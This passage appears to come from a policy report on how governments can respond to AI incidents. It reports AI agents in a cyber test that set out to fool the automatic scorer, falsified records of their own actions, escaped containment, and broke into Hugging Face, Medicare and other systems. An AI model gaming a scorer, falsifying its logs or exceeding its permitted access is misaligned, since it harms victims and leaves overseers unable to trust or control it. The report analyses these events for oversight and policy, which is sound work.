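These measures are least effective against a small group of attackers, who need only enough chips for themselves. The only reliable time to stop them from getting the weights is before publication. Hoefer similarly defends early controls, arguing that waiting for proof of a new danger may mean acting too late. But the decision whether to publish belongs to the developer and the host state. If they misjudge the risk, other countries bear the consequences and can't reverse them.

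### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In 2019, foreign regulators took an American aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX, out of service before the American government did. On 10 March, a 737 MAX operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189.

China grounded its 737 MAX fleet on 11 March. The EU followed on the 12th and also closed its airspace to foreign airlines flying the aircraft. That day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the design, still said it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on the 13th, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data on the flight path.

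Normally, the authority that certified an aircraft knows the design best and leads on safety, and others follow. But each country controls its own airspace and airlines, so none needed the FAA's agreement to ground the plane. US airlines operated only 74 of the 387 aircraft then in service, so foreign regulators could have grounded about four-fifths of the fleet even if the FAA had never changed its mind.

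The EU is in a similar position with a model sold in Europe. It can bar European companies from using the model even if the United States considers it safe. Here too, the effect depends on where people use the product rather than where the manufacturer is. The American lead in compute doesn't affect how many dispatchers use an agent in Europe. If most of a model's customers are abroad, foreign regulators acting together could remove it from most of its market.

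It is less certain that the foreign groundings pushed the FAA to act. The agency attributed its decision to the new evidence, but by then it was almost alone among major regulators, and political pressure at home was growing. An American government under similar pressure over an AI model might also give way, but one precedent is weak evidence that it would.

The comparison fails mainly because an AI model can do harm in a country where it isn't running. Germany can prevent 737 MAX crashes on its territory by forbidding the aircraft to fly there, but an AI agent on a server in Texas can still damage a German company's computers. Regulators could also identify every aircraft by its serial number and find it at an airport, which they can't do with downloaded weights. And two similar crashes in under five months were public knowledge, so the Chinese and European authorities had grounds for a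 precautionary ban without seeing Boeing's internal records. After an AI incident, the developer may have most of the evidence a regulator needs to decide whether there is anything to ban.

The comparison with aircraft also fits unreleased models poorly, because an agent that escapes from a test may not stay within the country where the test took place. Boeing continued to make test flights in the United States during the grounding, and foreign regulators had little reason to object because the aircraft stayed over American territory.

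The regulators also lifted their bans separately. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and the EU in January 2021, after requiring some changes of its own. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. The Commission could likewise keep a model out of Europe after Washington was satisfied with it. But an AI developer could replace a model several times in twenty months, and the Commission would have to decide whether its order covered the successors.

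## Evidence, warnings and defensive tools after an incident

Emergency measures usually require less authority than a recall. A hospital, for example, can fix its own servers without anyone's permission. But after an AI incident, responders also want to know what the agents did, why they did it and whether they are still running, and the developer has most of that information. Agents write out much of their reasoning as text before they act, which can show why they acted, but that text stays with the developer.

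| What responders need | Who has it | What outsiders can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Records of what the agents did | The developer; in part, the victims and any services the agents passed through | Their own logs |
| The agents' written reasoning | The developer | Nothing |
| The model, to see if it does the same again | The developer, while the weights are private | A similar model, which may behave differently |
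| People who know the model and the test | The developer | Outside experts, who need longer |
| The ability to stop the run | The developer or the owner of the data centre | Locking the agents out of their own systems |

The host state can order the developer to hand over its logs or stop a run, but only once it knows about an incident. The developer is therefore the first party that can block an emergency measure, and it can delay one unintentionally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents kept running for a week after their attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI didn't know they were responsible.

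### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model never intended for release, with some safeguards off to measure their full abilities. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents given an impossible task often looked for a way to cheat.

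There had been warnings for two months. According to OpenAI, agents in training began leaving each other messages on an internal software server in May, and one of its teams noticed the messages and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the server. It disconnected the server, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. No regulator or potential victim knew that OpenAI was deciding whether to continue the tests.

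The next day, agents found another way onto the internet. By 13 July they had broken into Hugging Face, run code on 41 of the workers that process its users' datasets, and copied four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that communicated on an improvised message board and found that about 700 of them joined the attack.

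Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with monitoring software that uses language models to sort security alerts. It cut the agents off on 13 July. It also closed the holes they had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had powered the attack, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

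OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert showed that agents were breaking into OpenAI's systems. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

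OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July it had shut down the research model's whole family except one little-used version, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

Hugging Face contained the damage to its own systems without help from OpenAI or the American government. It could lock the agents out but not shut them down, so they were still free to attack somebody else. The US Congress was considering a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. That power would have been no use before 20 July, because nobody knew which company to send the order to.

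Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI by itself. It already had the server name and had recovered many of the agents' logs from an outside service where the agents had run their code. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

The motive was much harder to see from outside. In early accounts, the assumed motive was to steal the answers to the agents' test. Transcripts of the agents' reasoning showed that they could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In an emergency, a defender who believed the first explanation might have removed the answers from Hugging Face and expected the attack to stop.

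The agents had also used other companies' services. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported on 28 July that the agents had broken into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. OpenAI's report identifies another affected service only as "Organization 1". OpenAI found no sign of harm there beyond the misuse of one account, but the service's other customers can't check this.

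### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, for an independent investigation. The parties agreed on terms on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack had ended, and three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The investigators received over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and they could question OpenAI's researchers. When they pointed out gaps in the first set of transcripts, OpenAI gave them a more complete one. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

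They couldn't run the research model that had led the attack. OpenAI had encrypted it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Nor could they search OpenAI's systems directly. They had to request data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. (They say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.)

The investigation was limited to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigation did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. That scope was enough for a study of how the agents behaved, but a government deciding whether the tests could safely resume would need the omitted information.

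Even full access to the logs might not have revealed everything the agents did, because in more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified the record of some of their actions. The cases investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but a more ambitious forgery would be harder to spot. Hugging Face's own logs help because they are a separate record of what the agents did on its systems.

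The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had.

Another difficulty was that OpenAI had invited the investigators voluntarily. They acknowledge that they knew a critical report could discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to conduct or at least review investigations of the most serious incidents.

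The main victim, Hugging Face, also had to ask for information. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and requested the details of the attack for others to study, along with $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. TechSpot later noted that OpenAI hadn't publicly agreed to release the agents' traces (the step-by-step records of what they did) or provide the computing power.

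Air accident investigators are in a stronger position than people investigating AI incidents. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the flight recorders are in the wreckage, whereas the closest equivalent for an AI agent is on the developer's servers. After the second 737 MAX crash, Ethiopia sent the recorders to France for analysis, so the United States never controlled the most important evidence.

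It also helped that OpenAI and Hugging Face were both American companies, since the FBI could investigate without asking another government for help. If the developer refused to cooperate with a victim in Finland, the Finnish police would have to ask the US government for help. Both countries have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which lets them ask each other to preserve computer data quickly. But the United States, as the host state, could also block the investigation by refusing the request if it thought that complying would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests.

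### Defending with a Chinese model

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models through their APIs. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the company's logs were full of real attack code and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. So the company ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own servers. According to Hugging Face, the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview on 2 August, Delangue said that his company could not have done this through an API, and that it had used a version of the Chinese model that Nvidia had modified.

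The case is good evidence that a victim can sometimes use other models in place of the holder's. Once the weights were public, Hugging Face didn't need permission from Z.ai or any government to use them. It also avoided sending the stolen credentials in its logs to another company.

The task was fairly undemanding, though. Delangue said that "we defended ourselves with an open model", but his company's disclosure credits GLM-5.2 only with the forensic analysis, working out what the attackers had done. Finding an unknown flaw before an attacker does is harder, and the best downloadable models are still months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. Hugging Face also has its own servers and specialists, while a small hospital may have neither. Delangue is not a neutral witness either, since, as The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* points out, his entire business is hosting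 open models.

The American models may well have been able to do the work. METR and Redwood ran into similar safeguards when they began their analysis, and OpenAI switched the safeguards off for them. A holder that trusts a defender can give it a better tool than the defender could download, but the holder has to decide quickly. Hugging Face couldn't wait for several companies to work out who it was and what it wanted.

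According to Fortune (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the safeguards had impaired defence and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle easily. But looser safeguards would also help attackers. Developers could instead approve hospitals, security companies and foreign agencies in advance, though the holder would then decide who qualifies.

Chinese substitutes may also depend partly on American models. Michael Kratsios of the White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). If he is right, American developers could slow the development of future substitutes by preventing this kind of copying.

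The US government could also restrict Chinese models at home, an option The Next Web says it was debating in the weeks after the breach. American victims would then have fewer models to use in an emergency, while victims in Europe and Asia could still use the Chinese ones.

### Which governments had access to the restricted models

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to large American companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to several dozen organisations that maintain important software. They could then find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had a comparable model.

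Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also got access and published its results within days of the announcement. It relies on agreements with developers and has no legal power to demand access to a model. The European Commission asked Anthropic for access but was still in talks weeks later. Britain already had a team of specialists that developers were used to working with. The difference had little to do with who was at risk, since a flaw in widely used banking software would threaten Frankfurt as much as London.

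Even Britain's access is insecure. The June order to Anthropic made no exception for officials of friendly governments.

The American government has the best access, and has a policy of reviewing models for up to 30 days before release. But that review wouldn't have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

A government without access still benefits when others find and fix flaws. If a Glasswing company fixes a flaw in an operating system, European users get the same update as American ones. Software that only a few countries use may not be checked this way. Suppose the rail company's dispatching system comes from a small Belgian supplier that isn't part of the project. Neither the supplier nor the Belgian authorities can search the code with Mythos, and an attacker with a similar model may find a flaw first.

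The Belgian authorities would also have trouble judging a warning. If Anthropic said that a new model could disable railway signals, the authorities would have to rely on the company's tests or another government's. Acting on a false alarm could stop trains needlessly, but waiting for proof could do more harm. After an incident, they couldn't run the model again to check whether the developer's correction had worked.

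Different users can have different levels of access to AI models. The model a bank uses through an API may refuse to analyse attack code, as Hugging Face found. A tester may get the same model with those safeguards off, but may still not get the unreleased model that caused the incident. A promise of access is therefore of little use to another government unless it specifies which model, under what restrictions and how soon after an incident.

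None of these problems arises with downloadable models. British and American testers could examine Kimi K3 without depending on Moonshot's servers, and Belgium could do the same if it had the chips and specialists.

### Detecting an incident from outside

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government did not tell other countries. On the morning of 28 April, a worker set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. The staff suspected a leak in their own reactor until other places in Sweden reported similar readings. Wind data then pointed to the Soviet Union as the source, and the mix of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor. When Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, Soviet officials at first denied knowing of an accident, but they announced one that evening.

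After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Sweden could tell that there had been an accident and roughly where, but not what had caused it. In August, Soviet scientists gave the IAEA in Vienna a detailed account that put most of the blame on the plant's operators. The agency's safety advisers revised that view in 1992, after learning more about the defects in the reactor's design.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident opened for signature in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and the Soviet Union signed it at once. Members must promptly report an accident if its radiation could significantly affect another country, and give details such as the time, place and likely cause. The Soviet government probably gave up little by signing, since its neighbours would detect the next large release anyway.

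The inquiry into the origin of COVID-19 went much worse. An expert group set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) published its findings in June 2025, more than five years after the outbreak in Wuhan. It had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more information about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and details of work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. China had not provided them. The group thought the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China maintains that it has cooperated fully.

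Other countries could respond to the disease without those records. On 11 January 2020, researchers in Shanghai and Sydney published the virus's genome, and laboratories around the world used it to design tests and vaccines without needing to know whether the virus had come from a market or a laboratory. China's refusal most hurt governments that wanted to prevent another outbreak of the same kind, because they needed to know the virus's origin.

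The Hugging Face breach came to light much as Chernobyl did. The agents left traces on systems outside the developer's control, and a victim noticed them before the developer did. The search for the cause was more like the inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, since one party held the best evidence and decided how much to share. OpenAI shared much more than China did, but another developer might not, especially if it faced large claims for damages.

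Under a notification treaty modelled on the nuclear one, a government might not learn of an AI incident soon enough to warn others. This is mostly not a problem for nuclear accidents, because a government is likely to know within hours that one of its reactors has exploded. OpenAI itself took a week to connect its agents with the attack, so the American government had no warning to pass on during that time. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, OpenAI's report would have been due by 25 July, five days after it made the connection and twelve days after Hugging Face had ended the attack.

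Earlier warnings will have to come from victims and from the services that AI agents pass through. Cloud and software companies could keep the relevant logs for longer, and governments could plant false passwords online that raise an alarm when anyone tries them. These measures don't need the developer's help, but many of the services are American, and the US government could make it harder for them to share what they find.

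Victims and developers should also be able to match the evidence faster. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by comparing stolen credentials and the name of a server. If victims had been able to send such details to a clearing house, and developers had been required to check them against their own records, OpenAI might have recognised its server within a day or so of the attack. A group of governments could run the clearing house without the United States, and could require developers that sell in their markets to take part. Australia would have a reason to join, because it got late notice of the intrusion into its health database.

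Other governments would learn of an incident confined to the developer's systems only if the developer, one of its employees or the American government told them. When agents took over part of OpenAI's own computing cluster on 19 July, Hugging Face had no way of seeing it.

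## Penalties against the holder, and retaliation

Penalties ought to be the response that depends least on the holder, and Australia has had a good opportunity to impose one. In June 2026 an American company's agent broke into an Australian government system. The company apologised, but by the start of December nobody had paid a fine or faced a charge.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's agent was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of the state of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November.

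After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June. It found that the server would run instructions sent through the public reporting interface without a password. It read internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

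OpenAI didn't notice the Australian intrusion for almost eight weeks. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company reviewed billions of training and test runs, and by 12 August its security team had written up the intrusion. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

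Of the 92 days between the breach and that moment, OpenAI was unaware of the breach for 54 and knew about it without reporting it for another 29. Australian officials account for the other nine. The 29 days mattered most for safety, because someone else could still have found the flaw.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the Medicare breach public two weeks after the email. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's models had also got into a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales, used an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system, and extracted hidden details about a database of bushfires.

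#### Why nobody prosecuted

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company". Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) also quotes a lawyer, Blaine Hattie, who explains why a prosecution would be hard. The obvious offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, which requires proof of intention and knowledge. An AI agent has no legal personality, so a prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI itself had both, and OpenAI says it never meant the agent to do this.

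Distance is a smaller problem, because Australia's Criminal Code covers access from abroad if the result occurs in Australia. The Code also lets a court attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose culture tolerated the offence. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI tolerated break-ins by giving internet access to agents without safeguards and barely watching them. That would be a bold argument, and nobody appears to have tried it.

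The police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* from HeadTopics, which compiles its stories from other outlets' reports. HeadTopics also states that the agent broke no current law, while ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says only that this is unclear. ABC's account is safer because no court has considered the question.

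The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that Australian law gives a firm 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. No equivalent rule covered a developer whose agent had broken into someone else's system. If OpenAI had faced the same limit from 12 August, it would have had to give notice by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such incidents. According to ČT24, they conceded that for now they decide for themselves whether to report.

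#### The 18 recommendations

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had ordered after the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a planned regulator that could penalise developers for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or reporting incidents late. However, EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommends that officials consider reporting rules, but does not itself create a duty or set a start date. The government plans to put a bill to parliament in 2027.

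One recommendation would directly address the problem Hattie described by creating a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a harmful model and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop the harm. Australia has had an offence of this type for foreign bribery since 2024. If an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it. Under a similar offence for AI, a prosecutor could examine how well the developer had supervised its agents and wouldn't need to show that anyone intended a break-in. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, wants to rule out the argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

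#### Did anyone block the response?

The American government probably did not prevent a prosecution in Australia. A prosecution needed a suitable offence, a report to the police and evidence of what OpenAI knew. Australia controlled the first two. OpenAI held much of the evidence, and the American government might have refused to help obtain it, but the police never opened a case and so never asked. No public account shows the American government objecting to a prosecution.

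Australian law did not require developers to report incidents, and it was unclear whether its untested access offence covered what happened in June. New offences won't normally apply to past conduct, so OpenAI is likely to escape punishment under them.

Deterrence is harder to rule out. A government that wanted to test the access offence could easily have reported the breach to its own police. Canberra also hopes that AI companies will build data centres in Australia, and HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* describes Albanese as trying to regulate them without scaring off the investment. But a simpler explanation for the restraint is that the breach apparently did little harm. The data were aggregate statistics, the government has since published what the agent took, and Albanese called the direct consequences minor. The government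 has also promised a new regulator for the companies with "significant penalties", which it would be unlikely to do if it were afraid of them or of Washington.

### What a country can do to a firm

#### Fines

The European Union already has the kind of penalty that Australia is still planning. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. The grounds include withholding documents, refusing access for testing and ignoring a request to restrict or withdraw a model. A firm with $40 billion in turnover faces at most:

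0.03 × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

That is about eleven days' revenue. Whether it is enough depends on what obeying would cost. In the earlier example, withdrawing a model from the EU for a year cost the developer $500 million. If the developer were certain of the maximum fine, obeying would be cheaper. If it put the chance at one in three, refusing would cost $400 million on average and would look cheaper. The two options cost the same when the chance of the maximum fine is about 42%.

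The cap is also weaker for a fast-growing company, because it is based on the previous year's turnover. If this firm's revenue has since doubled to $80 billion, the maximum fine is 1.5% of its current revenue. Article 101 also provides no daily penalty for a firm that keeps refusing, although the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does.

The Commission can collect from whatever the firm has in Europe, including money that European customers owe it. American courts traditionally don't enforce another country's fines, so a firm that had left Europe completely could ignore the fine. But if a fifth of its $40 billion comes from the EU, leaving would cost it $8 billion a year, so it would rather pay.

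This is why fines and market access work together. ABC News reports that Australia's planned standards would likewise apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate there. But Australia's economy is about a tenth the size of the EU's, so a developer might consider leaving if the rules were expensive enough. It would be harder to leave several smaller countries that all had the same rule.

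#### Purchasing, permits and arrests

Governments are also customers, and they can stop using a developer's products without its home country's agreement. In February 2025, Australia banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from government devices on security grounds. The developer's direct loss from such a ban may be small, though banks and hospitals may follow the government's lead.

Australia could also withhold permission to build data centres. When the Medicare story broke, OpenAI had a local partner for a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney, and Anthropic had one for a 2.16-gigawatt site in Queensland, according to The Straits Times. Both projects were waiting for official clearance. The Queensland site alone would exceed OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025, so a refusal would hurt. But Australia would lose the investment, and the developer could look for a site abroad.

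Criminal law can reach individuals when they travel. In August 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when his plane landed near Paris. The accusations included refusing to give investigators information. A month later, Telegram said it would hand over users' phone numbers and internet addresses in response to valid legal requests. France had jurisdiction over Durov because he was on its soil. To try an executive who stayed in California, it would have to request extradition, which the host state could refuse.

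### Supplies the holder needs

Some countries have little frontier compute but make inputs essential to building it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) explains when a state can use such a position as a weapon. Networks for payments, data or parts tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"), if it also has the laws and agencies to do so.

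Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under an EU rule, after strong American pressure. The company was under European law, but the United States had enough power over SWIFT's client banks to influence how Europe used the company.

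The holder of a closed AI model can see from its records what customers ask the model, and it can close their accounts. But the United States is the customer in the supply of chips.

| What the American firms need | Who provides it | What the provider needs from the United States | When a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker | Light sources and other parts made in America | Mostly when chip factories next expand; sooner if it included repairs |
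| Advanced AI chips | TSMC, mainly in Taiwan | Design software, factory equipment, orders and military support | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips | Mostly SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea | Factory equipment, orders and a military alliance | Within months |
| European customers | The EU, through access to its market | AI models and cloud services | At once |

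In every row, each side depends on the other, and the American side can usually hurt the provider sooner. Taiwan could stop shipping new chips, but it relies on American weapons to deter an invasion. The Dutch government controls ASML's export licences, but ASML can't build its most advanced machines without its American factories. The Netherlands has used this power at Washington's urging, refusing since 2019 to license exports of those machines to China.

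A cut-off also doesn't affect chips already running. If the total stock of chips doubles every nine months, as new capacity has, halting all shipments for nine months would leave the world with half the compute it would otherwise have had. The American share wouldn't change, because nobody else would be getting chips either. To reduce that share, Taiwan and South Korea would have to keep supplying other customers while refusing American ones.

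So this is poorly suited to an emergency, but it might help in a dispute that lasts a year, such as one over whether the United States will let its developers hand records to foreign investigators. A threat could also work before anyone carries it out, because AI companies raise money on the promise of future capacity.

In 2025, the Dutch faced retaliation from a country with a chokepoint of its own. That September, their government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen, because it feared the company would move its technology to China. Within days, China barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, where the company packaged most of its chips, and European carmakers began running short. The Dutch government had the legal powers it needed, but its country's industry couldn't go without the chips for long, and it suspended the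 order in November after China had started letting shipments through.

### How retaliation can stop a response

Tariff threats can deter a single government from issuing a fine and can also break up a coalition. In the earlier example of ten equal countries, a power that wanted to stop the pause would have to frighten only three of them.

A threat comes closest to blocking a response in the strict sense when it targets something the response depends on. In August 2025, President Trump threatened countries that tax or regulate American technology companies with higher tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips. Suppose Belgian investigators were analysing the rail agent's logs on an American cloud service. If the US government ordered the service to cut off the investigators' access and they had nowhere else to run the analysis in time, the investigation would fail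 even if the Belgian government was willing to accept the tariffs.

Tariffs can cost far more than the penalty that provoked them. The EU sells the United States a little over €500 billion of goods a year. An extra tariff of one percentage point would bring in up to €5 billion, more than four times the $1.2 billion fine. American importers would bear some of the cost, which gives the president a reason not to carry out the threat. But European car and medicine makers, who have nothing to do with the incident, would press the Commission to settle.

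#### The fine against X

In late 2025, the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social media platform, €120 million, partly because X's blue checkmarks misled users about whether an account was genuine. It was the first fine under the Digital Services Act. X asked the EU's General Court to annul it.

In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case. Boston 25 News reports that the department accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", and warned of consequences for other American firms that sell digital services in Europe. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission had plenty of evidence and the court would decide. He said he didn't expect the case to affect trade talks with Washington.

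Joining a lawsuit is a mild form of resistance. If the court admits the United States to the case, the government can present its arguments to European judges but cannot veto their decision. The application matters more as a signal to developers that their government may help them contest a fine under the AI Act, and to the Commission that it should expect more expensive litigation.

Other American measures were harsher. In May 2025, the State Department said it would refuse visas to foreign officials who, in its view, censored Americans. After the fine against X, it barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had promoted the Digital Services Act, and four people from organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. The US trade office also named European companies that might face fees or restrictions if the EU didn't change course, including the AI developer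 Mistral.

#### Have threats changed decisions?

The clearest case is Canada's digital services tax. Large technology companies were due to make their first payments on 30 June 2025, for revenue going back to 2022. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. On 29 June, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax, and said it was doing so to let the talks resume. It had defended the tax until that week, and nothing else of note had changed. Canada was unusually exposed because about three-quarters of its goods exports went to the United States. Despite the concession, Trump broke off talks again in October over a television advertisement.

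European decisions have been harder to change. In September 2025, the Commission was about to fine Google for abusing its position in online advertising when the EU's trade commissioner reportedly objected, while a tariff deal was still fragile. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later anyway. Trump threatened new tariffs in response, but the Commission fined X three months later. In January 2026, a month after the visa bans, the Commission opened a new investigation into X over its chatbot, Grok.

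Australia also went ahead with its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 in December 2025, although the policy had angered the Trump administration. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks the Australian government either doesn't expect American retaliation over AI or has decided that voters' concerns matter more.

It is less clear why the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. American officials had criticised the Act, but dozens of European companies had asked for a delay, and the technical standards were late. The EU might have postponed the duties even without the American threats.

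These cases probably understate the effect of threats, because a regulator that drops a case out of fear rarely says so. Regulators can also reduce a fine under pressure without disclosing it. Still, the public record doesn't support the view that Washington can stop regulators in a large market from penalising an American firm. Washington did stop Canada, which had more to lose, and a joint response made up mostly of countries in Canada's position would be fragile.

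None of these disputes began with an AI incident. Voters may accept higher costs to punish a firm whose software stopped their trains than to defend rules about social media checkmarks. But the American government regards AI as more important to national security than social media, and may be willing to retaliate more harshly.

### What international law allows

A country that fines a developer for harm on its territory is applying its own law, so it doesn't have to show that the United States did anything wrong. To hold the United States itself responsible, it has to show that the US government broke an international obligation.

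#### When a firm's acts count as a state's

The usual starting point is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under them, a private firm's act counts as the state's in a few situations:

- The law gives the firm governmental powers, and it was using them.
- The firm acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
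- The state later acknowledged and adopted the act as its own.

Courts have read "control" narrowly. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that American support for the Contras wasn't enough to attribute their abuses of civilians to the United States. Attribution required proof that the United States had effective control over the operations in question. Washington had nothing like that control over the agent that searched for Victorian medicine statistics, and buying OpenAI's services or approving its chip exports wouldn't establish it.

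The answer would change if an American agency hired a developer to break into a foreign network. It is less clear if the agency orders a lawful task and an AI agent breaks in on its own initiative. The International Law Commission's commentary suggests that a state giving lawful instructions doesn't generally take on the risk that private parties will carry them out unlawfully. The commission's members were thinking of people, who can usually tell when they are exceeding an order. A government would have a weaker excuse if it knew that an agent often exceeded its instructions.

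#### The duty to prevent harm

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop a private firm from causing harm in another state. From 1896, a smelter at Trail in British Columbia sent sulphur fumes across the border into Washington State, where they damaged crops and timber. The United States brought a complaint, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible, even though a private company owned the smelter. The tribunal said that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

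In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice stated a broader duty. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it didn't find that Albania had laid them. A state therefore has to use the means it reasonably has to act on dangers it knows about, but it doesn't have to guarantee that no harm will cross its border.

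A claim over Medicare would be weakest on whether the US government knew of the agent's activities. Nothing public suggests that it did in June, when OpenAI itself didn't. Australia would have a stronger case over a similar break-in today, because the US government has known since July that developers' agents can escape from tests. Australia could argue that an attentive government would have required better containment by now.

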